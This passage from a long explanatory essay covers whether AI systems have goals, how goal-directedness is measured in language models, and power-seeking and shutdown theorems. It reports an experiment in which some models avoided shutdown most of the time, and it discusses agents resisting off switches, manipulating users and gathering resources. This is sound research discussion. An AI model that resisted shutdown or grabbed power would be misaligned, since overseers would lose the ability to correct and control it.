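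Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable wish or a mistake, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. One such assumption is Dietrich and List's definition of a preference as whatever motivates an agent to act. Under that definition, the creature that seeks the lowest score prefers the acts it scores at −1, and it differs from the first creature only in how it writes its numbers. The creature with the constant reward differs in more than notation, because it never compares its options.

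### What is true of the twitching creature?

For a strict behaviourist who has seen only the twitches, act-based, exact-history and constant utility functions all fit the behaviour, and there is no fact about which is true.

If we also count what the creature would choose, as Thoma does, there are more facts to find. If it would always return to its routine after a slip, as in the two-step world, act-based utility would summarise its behaviour better. If preferring one movement to another just means reliably choosing it, constant utility is false of any creature whose twitches follow a fixed rule. But no one could ever offer the creature a choice between two complete histories, so when utility functions differ only about such choices, a behaviourist has nothing that could make one of them true.

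For a mentalist, the answer depends on what produces the twitches. Act-based utility is true if something in the creature compares possible movements and selects the one it favours. Exact-history utility is true if the creature twitches because the twitch belongs to a course of events that it somehow represents and favours. Constant utility is true if it compares outcomes and finds them all equally good. A mentalist can also reject all three. Shah's robot, whose motors are wired to a random number generator, compares nothing, so it has no preferences. It is not indifferent in the way that a person who has considered two teas and likes them equally is. This is the mentalist's best answer to Shah's construction, but it requires the account of inner preferences that Ngo found missing.

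Dennett would probably also have rejected all three descriptions, without looking inside the creature, because none of them lets us predict a new twitch. The same is true of the lectern. If the creature began to mend its own broken wires and take shelter from the wind, we could predict a good deal by assuming that it wanted to go on twitching, and on Dennett's view it would then really want to.

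## Can goal-directedness be measured, and do current AI models show it?

Dennett's test is whether attributing a want to something helps us predict what it does, but the test doesn't provide a scale. Most attempts to measure goal-directedness create a scale by comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour. One names an outcome the agent is trying to bring about, and the other just lists the agent's responses. The outcome counts as a goal only if the first description predicts the behaviour better than the list does, or predicts it equally well and is shorter.

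### Why a copied policy gains nothing

Suppose a creature lives in a maze of 100 squares with no loops, so there is only one shortest route between any two squares. On each square it tries to move in one of four directions. A choice among four takes 2 bits, so a list of its moves for every square takes 200 bits. But if the creature always takes the shortest route to one particular square, we can describe its moves by naming that square and giving a method for finding the shortest route on a map. Naming the square takes 7 bits, since 7 bits can distinguish up to 128 squares, and the length of the method doesn't grow with the maze.

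Shah's function U(h, a) has to specify which move earns the point on each square, so it contains the same 200 bits. The description also needs an instruction to choose the highest-scoring move, so it is slightly longer than the list. Exact-history utility needs 2 bits for every step of the favoured history and doesn't predict moves on squares outside that history. Constant utility takes almost no space, but it fits every policy, so we would still need the list.

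Naming a destination also lets us predict moves we haven't seen. If we have watched the creature on 20 of the 100 squares, a list of those moves doesn't help us predict its moves on the other 80. But if we think it is heading for a certain square, we can predict them all, and we may turn out to be wrong. Only a few hundred of the 4^100 possible policies head for a single square, so an arbitrary policy would almost certainly not fit. This doesn't overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because we have assumed that the creature is good at getting what it wants.

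### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a probability. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that goes straight from what it has observed and done to its next move. They call it an agent if we describe it by a utility function and assume that it usually takes the best move. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices we are considering, and G the same average for agents. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, we should conclude:

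P(agent) = G / (G + D)

In the general version, each extra bit in a description halves its weight in the average, so a long description has to predict much better than a short one to contribute as much.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They considered only devices whose moves depend on the square ahead and the previous move, and only agents with one of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its behaviour was over 200 million times more probable for a device than for an agent. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its behaviour was about 900 times more probable for an agent. A roundabout trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, was also strong evidence for an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach. The method gave random movement a 92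 percent probability of coming from a device.

These results depend on which goals an agent is allowed to have. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Describing the triangle as a device explains this run better if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but describing it as an agent explains the run far better if agents may occasionally switch goals.

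The circling triangle counts as a device partly because none of the four goals rewards running in circles. If we allowed an act-based function that gave a point for each step of the circle, describing the triangle as an agent would predict the circling as well as describing it as a device. Only the penalty for length would then count against the agent description. Orseau and colleagues noticed a related problem with weights that also penalize slow computation. Their method doesn't penalize the computation agents use to plan, so if we can rewrite every device as an agent, everything may look like an agent. They suggested penalizing the length of a utility function twice as heavily. This would count against Shah's construction, but observers choose the size of the penalty.

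A high probability of being an agent also doesn't show that a system plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that plays at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so describing it as wanting to win is much simpler. By this standard, a system of learned responses counts as an agent if the responses serve some simple goal well enough.

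### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict an agent's choices if we assume that it is pursuing a given utility function than if we guess blindly. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy here is a measure of randomness. For each level of success that an agent could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the utility function and the level of success. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the agent:

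MEG(π) = the maximum over π′ of the average, when the agent follows π, of Σ [log π′(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the agent's actual policy and π′ is one of the predicting policies. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, d is what it chooses, s is what it knows when it chooses, and n is the number of options it has.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of going towards the cheese. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese. It is also 0.69 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable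 from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make MEG negative in such cases.

The same formula applies to the two-step world, where the agent chooses L and then R. It makes two choices, each between two options, so the highest possible score is 2 × 0.69 ≈ 1.39. For the outcome-based function, L and R are again steps along a line, and utility is highest when the agent ends where it began.

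| Utility function | What it predicts | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Act-based | L, then R | 1.39 |
| Exact-history | L, then R | 1.39 |
| Constant | Nothing | 0 |
| Outcome-based | The second step undoes the first | 0.69 |

The utility functions that copy the agent's behaviour score higher than the one that describes an ordinary goal, ending where it began, because that goal doesn't determine the agent's first step. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score relative to its own actions if we allow any utility function. They avoid this by letting us choose which variables the utility function may depend on and leave out the agent's actions. If utility may depend only on the final position, the highest score available in the table is 0.69. An agent also scores 0 for any variable it can't affect.

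The two copying functions score differently when chance affects what happens. Suppose the creature with ten scripted movements has two options per step, always keeps to its script, and faces a 20 percent chance of wind at each step. The act-based function predicts all ten choices and scores 6.93. The exact-history function predicts choices only until the wind first blows, which gives 4.46 choices on average and a score of 3.09.

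A constant utility function always has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 0. If you add a tiny preference to it, the result has the same MEG as the preference alone, however small the preference is, because adding a constant to a utility function or rescaling it doesn't change MEG.

The measure also gives lower scores for goals that are easier to achieve. In a small grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies that were optimal for reaching a target area, which they enlarged one square at a time. The score for the true goal fell as the area grew, because success became weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better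 than the true goal did.

An agent with a strong goal can also get a low score if we leave out the variable it cares about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a set of variables gives for goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative, since the text is the model's behaviour.

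### Consistent answers about outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of outcomes to 23 large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asked which outcome they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. This is close to the test Wentworth had in mind, because the outcomes are fixed in advance. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in a quarter of all triples. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of triples.

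Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They let each outcome's utility vary randomly around an average, so that a model could sometimes pick the outcome it usually ranks lower. The fit was better for larger models, which also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility, including when they had to judge the probabilities themselves.

The researchers ran two further tests for something more like a goal. One used 20 small scenarios in which either of two starting situations could lead to a good or a bad ending. In larger models, the value of a starting situation more closely matched the value of its likely endings, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. In the other test, they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest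 models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

All of these tests measure the consistency of stated choices. They are evidence against the idea that the models answer at random, but a system can rank outcomes consistently without caring which one happens. Someone who had memorized a critic's film ratings could say which of any two films was better without wanting to see either. In this experiment the model acts only by printing "A" or "B", and a learned habit of printing the letter that fits its training would produce the same answers. Even the scenarios don't show that the model cares about outcomes, because it could learn from ordinary text which situations people value as steps towards something else.

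Later work has also questioned whether one ranking is enough to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that cycles are random errors around a single ranking. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed, so changes in those can't explain them. In its answers to moral dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b broke a stricter form of transitivity: if a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The violations clustered in blocks of related items. They don't by themselves refute Mazeika and colleagues' approach, which lets some outcomes vary more than others, but the systematic pattern suggests that a model may use different rankings for different comparisons.

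### Do the preferred outcomes motivate anything?

A model that cares about an outcome should have some reason to work for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. It first used the same kind of survey as Mazeika and colleagues, with outcomes such as saving lives in various countries or adopting certain policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting.

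Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the two entries without being told which version of the prompt each came from.

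The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written after an explicit appeal to make an effort beat ordinary ones 76.8 percent of the time. The models also responded to what the prompt promised. When winning would fund something harmful, they wrote worse entries, which won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

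This experiment can partly distinguish caring about an outcome from merely ranking it. It is evidence against the view that the survey answers reveal something the models will work for in any setting. But an agent that did care might behave the same way if it didn't believe in the sponsor, or if it thought both outcomes were good enough to deserve its best work. The effect of harmful outcomes doesn't show that the models care either, since training them to avoid helping with harm could produce that effect directly.

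Zhou and Ackerman's result is also compatible with models' preferences sometimes affecting what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studies models' choices among real tasks rather than their answers about imaginary outcomes. It again finds that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences, though it cites other research that found only moderate coherence in such choices. A consistent preference for some tasks over others would fit act-based utility quite well, because the model may like doing a task without caring about the outcome.

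### Using one's abilities on a set task

We can avoid guessing what a model wants by giving it a goal and measuring how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a study that Shah co-wrote, defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. The formula is:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

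Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give 14 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it builds 17 cm, its score is 3/4. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The researchers worked out each model's abilities by testing parts of the task separately. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest of up to five blocks and stack them. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent, so a careful model would measure several times and take the average. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded the size of its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully in the full task as it had for the single block.

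Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure more often, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't show how goal-directed the newest models are.

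Because the researchers choose the goal before they see the behaviour, nobody can raise a model's score by inventing an act-based function afterwards. One task also replaced 20 percent of the model's actions with random ones, so a fixed sequence of movements would often fail. But a model that had learned good responses to building tasks, including what to do after a mistake, could score as well as one that chose each action for its result. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, training may have taught models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, not any goals of the model's own.

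### Variable errors and the "hot mess" dispute

Instead of measuring success, one can look at how a model fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors look like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like confusion. The work came out of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. It divides error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next:

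error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 7, its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. If it outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 1.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, it was also higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both halves, so the rise wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues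 concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

The essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this isn't what people usually mean by incoherence. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to everything, has no variance and so counts as perfectly coherent. A model that makes almost no errors can count as very incoherent if those few are random, yet it might still be able to pursue a harmful goal effectively. The essay adds that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments.

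One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that something like "consistency of errors across samples" would be more precise. This author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. Another essay, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer, but argues that at least three different mechanisms cause this, each with its own remedy.

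The measure doesn't distinguish an agent that cares about outcomes from one that follows learned responses, because either can be consistent or variable. A traveller who wants to be in Paris by Friday may fly one week and take the train the next. She looks incoherent if we score her route, but perfectly coherent if we score where she is on Friday. A creature that always makes the same useless twitch looks coherent on either score.

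### Rotated mazes and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by changing the circumstances around a fixed goal and also looking inside the model. The model had to reach a goal square in grids with up to 15 squares on each side. Rotating the grids, reflecting them or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't relying on a bias towards one direction or a memorized route. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

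When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the key was useless for reaching the goal square. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. An outcome-based utility function therefore predicts most of the model's moves, and a learned response to keys helps predict the rest.

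To see whether the model represented the grid, they trained a small separate network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 percent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58 percent would have been right on the reconstructed map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Overall, though, the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did (about 87 percent compared with 82.5 percent).

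Another network predicted the model's upcoming moves from the model's internal activity. Just before the model acted, the network predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in about 7 percent of cases, far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing.

This evidence is closer to what a mentalist wants than any record of choices, but a mentalist also needs the internal states to cause the behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity to move the apparent position of the model or its goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They therefore left open whether the model uses the map and plan they read from it.

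## Which kinds of utility give an agent reason to seek power or resist shutdown?

Omohundro, who brought money pumps into arguments about AI, also argued that a capable machine would protect itself and gather resources almost whatever its goal. For example, a chess-playing robot can't win games while it is off, so if it wants to win, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. It has these reasons even if nobody gave it a desire to survive or to own things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that the same means are useful for many different final goals.

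The argument starts from the premise that the agent wants something its survival would help bring about. We can't assume this just because an agent maximizes utility.

### When extra resources are worth having

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned part of Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad groups it with several later results meant to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power.

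Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a universe into regions. The agent cares what happens in some of them and is indifferent to the others, which might include the region where people live. They prove (Theorem 2) that every optimal strategy interferes with a region the agent is indifferent to if the agent can get more resources out of that region than it uses there, and if the extra resources let it reach strictly higher utility than it could without them. Interfering then gives the agent useful resources and harms nothing it cares about, so leaving the region alone can't be optimal.

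The twitching creature fails the requirement of strictly higher utility under all three of Grace's descriptions. If it cares only about making the right twitch now, it can already get a utility of 1, and more energy or metal won't raise that. If it wants one exact history, acts included, then seizing anything that this history doesn't contain lowers its utility to 0. If its utility is constant, nothing can raise it.

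An agent that adds up its successful movements can meet the requirement. In the ten-step example, a guard raised such an agent's expected utility from 8 to 9. An agent that wants an outcome in the ordinary sense doesn't always meet it. A traveller who wants only to be in Paris by Friday, and is certain to be there, gains nothing from a second ticket. But she is rarely certain, and if a second ticket would raise her chance of arriving from 98 to 99 percent, she has a reason to get one, provided she cares about nothing she would have to give up for it.

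### Counting reward functions

The AI researcher Alex Turner asked how many of the reward functions an agent might have make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. The player is at a junction. If he goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has utility 10 in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so going right is best twice as often as going left.

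Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a paper that Shah co-wrote, proved more general results for agents that move from state to state and receive a reward in each. In their main example, an agent chooses among three exits:

- Shutdown leads to a single state that the agent can never leave.
- The left exit leads to a room with two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them. It can visit the other and come back.
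- The right exit leads to a room with two places, and the agent can stay in either.

Everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, where the agent can also do more. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of matching places makes going right better. So of all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards, at least as many make going right better as make going left better. This holds however heavily the agent discounts the future.

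Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward, over a range of reward functions, that an agent could get from that state by acting optimally. Suppose that each place has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

For agents that maximize their average reward over the long run, most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many states in which they could settle. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care almost as much about the distant future as the present would also gather resources at other agents' expense, but didn't prove it. They also described an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

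Turner and Tadepalli later showed that similar results hold for agents that don't choose optimally, as long as we could redirect their choices by changing some setting, such as their utility function. Even a player who picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time, so a statistical tendency to stay alive doesn't show that an agent wants to. The tendency also depends on whether we count outcomes or acts, since a player who picked between left and right at random would survive only half the time.

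### States, movements and signals

The twitching creature shows how much this matters. Suppose someone is about to cut the wire to its leg. The creature can protect the wire or let the person cut it. It then sends two signals, each L or R. If the wire is intact, the leg moves left for each L and right for each R. If the wire is cut, the leg stays still, but the creature can still send signals.

Suppose every outcome has a different utility, and consider all the ways to assign these utilities to the outcomes. Each outcome is best in the same number of assignments, so we only have to count the outcomes.

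| What the utility function ranks | Outcomes with the wire intact | Outcomes with the wire cut | Arrangements that favour protecting the wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leg's final position | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The leg's movements | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| The leg's movements and the signals | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With ten signals instead of two, the fractions would be 2/3, 1,024/1,025 and 1/2.

Turner found the same pattern for an agent that flips pixels on a screen and can end its own control of them. Instrumental convergence was moderate for utility over states and very strong for utility over histories of what the agent observes. It disappeared for utility over histories that also include the agent's acts. He concluded that the best policy for a randomly chosen utility function of this last kind would usually look like random twitching.

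Turner's readers disagreed about what follows. One argued that adding a log of the agent's acts to the description of each state makes the convergence disappear in any environment. Turner's own text supports this, since he noted that utility over acts and observations becomes utility over observations if each observation includes the previous act. So instrumental convergence depends on both the environment and which differences can affect utility, and it disappears when every sequence of acts counts as a separate outcome.

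The result for histories with acts requires the agent to have equally many acts available whichever act it takes first. Turner's proof relies on this to pair each history that follows one first act with a history that follows another. If shutdown stopped the creature from sending signals at all, only one history would follow shutdown, even if we counted signals, and four fifths of the arrangements would favour avoiding it. Turner also assumed that chance plays no part. He expected little convergence if it did, but he didn't prove this.

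These counts cover all the utility functions of a certain kind and don't determine what any particular one favours, but Turner used them to work out what we can infer from an agent's coherence. He showed that preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms have the same statistical tendencies as the matching utility functions. If we learn that an agent has coherent preferences over states, we have some evidence that it would rather stay alive. But we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from coherence alone if its preferences are over histories that include its acts.

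One reader compared these results to an experiment with chess programs that gave every position a random value. Programs that looked further ahead consistently beat those that looked less far. They chose moves that left them with more legal moves later, because a larger set of future positions is more likely to contain one with a very high random value. Having many legal moves is also an advantage in real chess. The reader likened a program that looks only one move ahead to an agent with utility over its acts, since neither tends to keep its options open.

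### From counting to prediction

Turner came to think that the theorems had little practical bearing on AI. In 2023 he wrote that real policies aren't optimal and that a reward function isn't a goal, because rewards usually serve to adjust the network that produces an AI's behaviour. He still thought the theorems might apply to an AI that plans using a utility function of its own.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the same counting also supports an implausible conclusion. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. Dreamland contains more options than either of the rooms, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.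 But if a clever agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

The signals the creature sends down a cut wire raise the same difficulty. They turn one outcome into four, which affects its choice only if it cares about the differences among them.

Thorstad also objects that the number of ways to rearrange someone's values doesn't tell us how likely those values are. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues had already noted that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

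Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations it meets in training. They then considered a new situation where the agent can shut down or move to other states, some of which it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its rewards for shutdown and one of these recurring states gives a function that favours staying on, provided the agent discounts the future only a little. When there are many recurring states, far more of the reward functions favour staying on than shutting down.

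Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all reward functions that fit a system's training are equally likely, because training shapes how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations. For example, an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. This is a good objection to treating the counts as probabilities, but it doesn't show which goals a trained system will have. Thorstad also grants that training may include too little experience with requests to shut down.

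Even an agent that values power may be unwilling to use some means of getting it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that an AI would disempower humanity, we need to know what else it values and how much.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion in "Instrumental Divergence". According to Thorstad, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may tend to favour choices that preserve their options. But disempowering people might remove options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that tends to keep its options open won't necessarily try to maximise the chance that they stay open. Gallow concluded that we would have to assume more about what AI systems want before we could show that they will seek power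 in a worrying way.

Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, was a little more sympathetic in 2025. He thought the claim that power is useful for most goals had some truth but might not help us predict much. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. A large fortune and a seat in parliament, for instance, help with different things. Tarsney thought the claim was more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that could have the fortune, the seat and everything else wouldn't need to compare them.

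### A coherence theorem about final states

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell proved what they call a toy coherence theorem, which shows when observing a policy can rule out a utility function. In the theorem's setting, an agent moves deterministically through a series of states and values only the final one, and its choices can depend only on the time and its current state.

Suppose a traveller in Berkeley, San Jose or San Francisco can stay where she is each day or go to either of the other two cities. She cares only about which city she is in on the last day, and her policy is always to stay where she is. In Berkeley she stays when she could go to San Jose, so if her policy is optimal, Berkeley must be at least as good as San Jose. She also stays in San Jose when she could go to Berkeley, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies to San Francisco, so her policy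 is optimal only if her utility function gives all three final cities the same value.

The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at any time is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B from two different states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. If both choices are optimal, A and B must be equally valuable at that time, and so must the final states that the policy goes on to reach from them.

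Each inconsistency of this kind links two final states. If the links connect all the final states, only a constant utility function fits the policy. Otherwise, we can group the linked states and rank the groups by the agent's choices, which gives a utility function that assigns higher utility to some final states than to others.

The proof assumes that only final states have value, though it doesn't need a trader or a money pump. If we could also reward each step, we could give the traveller a point for every day she stayed put, as Shah's construction does. Any policy would then be optimal for some set of rewards that weren't all equal. And if all final states were equally valuable, every policy would be optimal. Wentworth and Lorell therefore think that coherence is informative only about choices made well before the results the agent cares about.

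Byrnes pointed out another case in which the theorem rules nothing out. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same final state. Then we can make any route optimal by giving the highest value to the state where it ends.

Recording the past in the final state can make an agent's conflicting choices consistent. Suppose someone goes to prize room A if he comes in by the front door and to prize room B if he comes in by the side door, though he could enter either room from either door. If the final state records only the room, the theorem implies that he values the rooms equally. But if it also records which door he used, there are four final states instead of two, and he can prefer A after using the front door and B after using the side door without contradiction.

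Different routes can lead to the same state, as far as anyone can measure. Byrnes therefore considered it a technicality to object, as with the musician's song, that the physical world always keeps some record of the past in its molecules. Someone who cares only about what is written in a ledger in 2050 can do anything for years and then alter the ledger. If nobody could alter it, Byrnes would say that the person really has a preference about what happens along the way.

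Wentworth agreed that Byrnes was technically correct. He added that the theorem assumes the agent can see the whole state at every step, which no real agent could do at the level of molecules. The proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the present state.

The theorem doesn't mention survival or resources, but it has content only when the agent can reach the same result in several ways and doesn't care which it takes. Turner's convergence likewise disappears when every sequence of acts counts as a different result. Omohundro's argument also works best for an agent that cares only about a distant result, because that agent treats everything it does before then as a means.

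### The off button

The philosopher Thornley studied an agent that can press its own off button, prevent someone else from pressing it, or leave it alone. He proved that, under six conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

If the agent can compare every pair of options, it will leave the button alone only when it values being shut down and staying on exactly equally. This tie is as easily broken as the indifference of an agent with constant utility, because a slight improvement in what the agent could do by staying on would give it a reason to interfere.

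One of the six conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad questions this condition using the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. The dog may prefer a history in which he hears the order and obeys to one in which he hears it and doesn't. An AI that cares about what people want could rank histories in the same way. It might also take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, which would give it a reason to comply even if it cared only about results.

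A commenter on Turner's work suggested a simple utility function over histories. Any history in which the agent disables its own off switch is worth 0, and every other history is worth some positive amount that depends on its final state. The agent cares about the final state but has a reason not to disable the switch, because doing so would make the history worth 0 however it ended.

A utility function with a list of forbidden acts rules out only the acts on that list. An agent might leave its off switch alone but talk its owner out of using it. Thornley expects it to be hard to train an AI not to resist shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown counts as resistance if the AI does it by manipulating its user, but not if it does it by satisfying her.

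In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether instructions affect how often language models avoid shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and went on to further problems 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

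Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions also explained how to shut down. These results don't show what kind of utility the models have, if any. A model might avoid shutdown because it has the goal of finishing the problems, or because it has learned to keep going until a task is done.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

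Thornley, whose criticism of coherence theorems also concerns completeness, proposes instead to train an AI to have preferences between histories of equal length, but none between histories of different lengths. He defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks each.

Even a thousand extra paperclips wouldn't make Thornley's agent prefer a long history to a short one, as they would if it valued all lengths equally. Its preferences are incomplete, like those of the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but it can still compare histories of the same length by utility.

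In Thornley's main example, an agent wants paperclips and people want to shut it down. It will run for either one step or two. Resisting shutdown makes two steps more likely but uses effort that would have made one paperclip.

| Choice | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90 percent) | 3 paperclips (10 percent) | 1.2 |
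| Resist | 0 paperclips (10 percent) | 2 paperclips (90 percent) | 1.8 |

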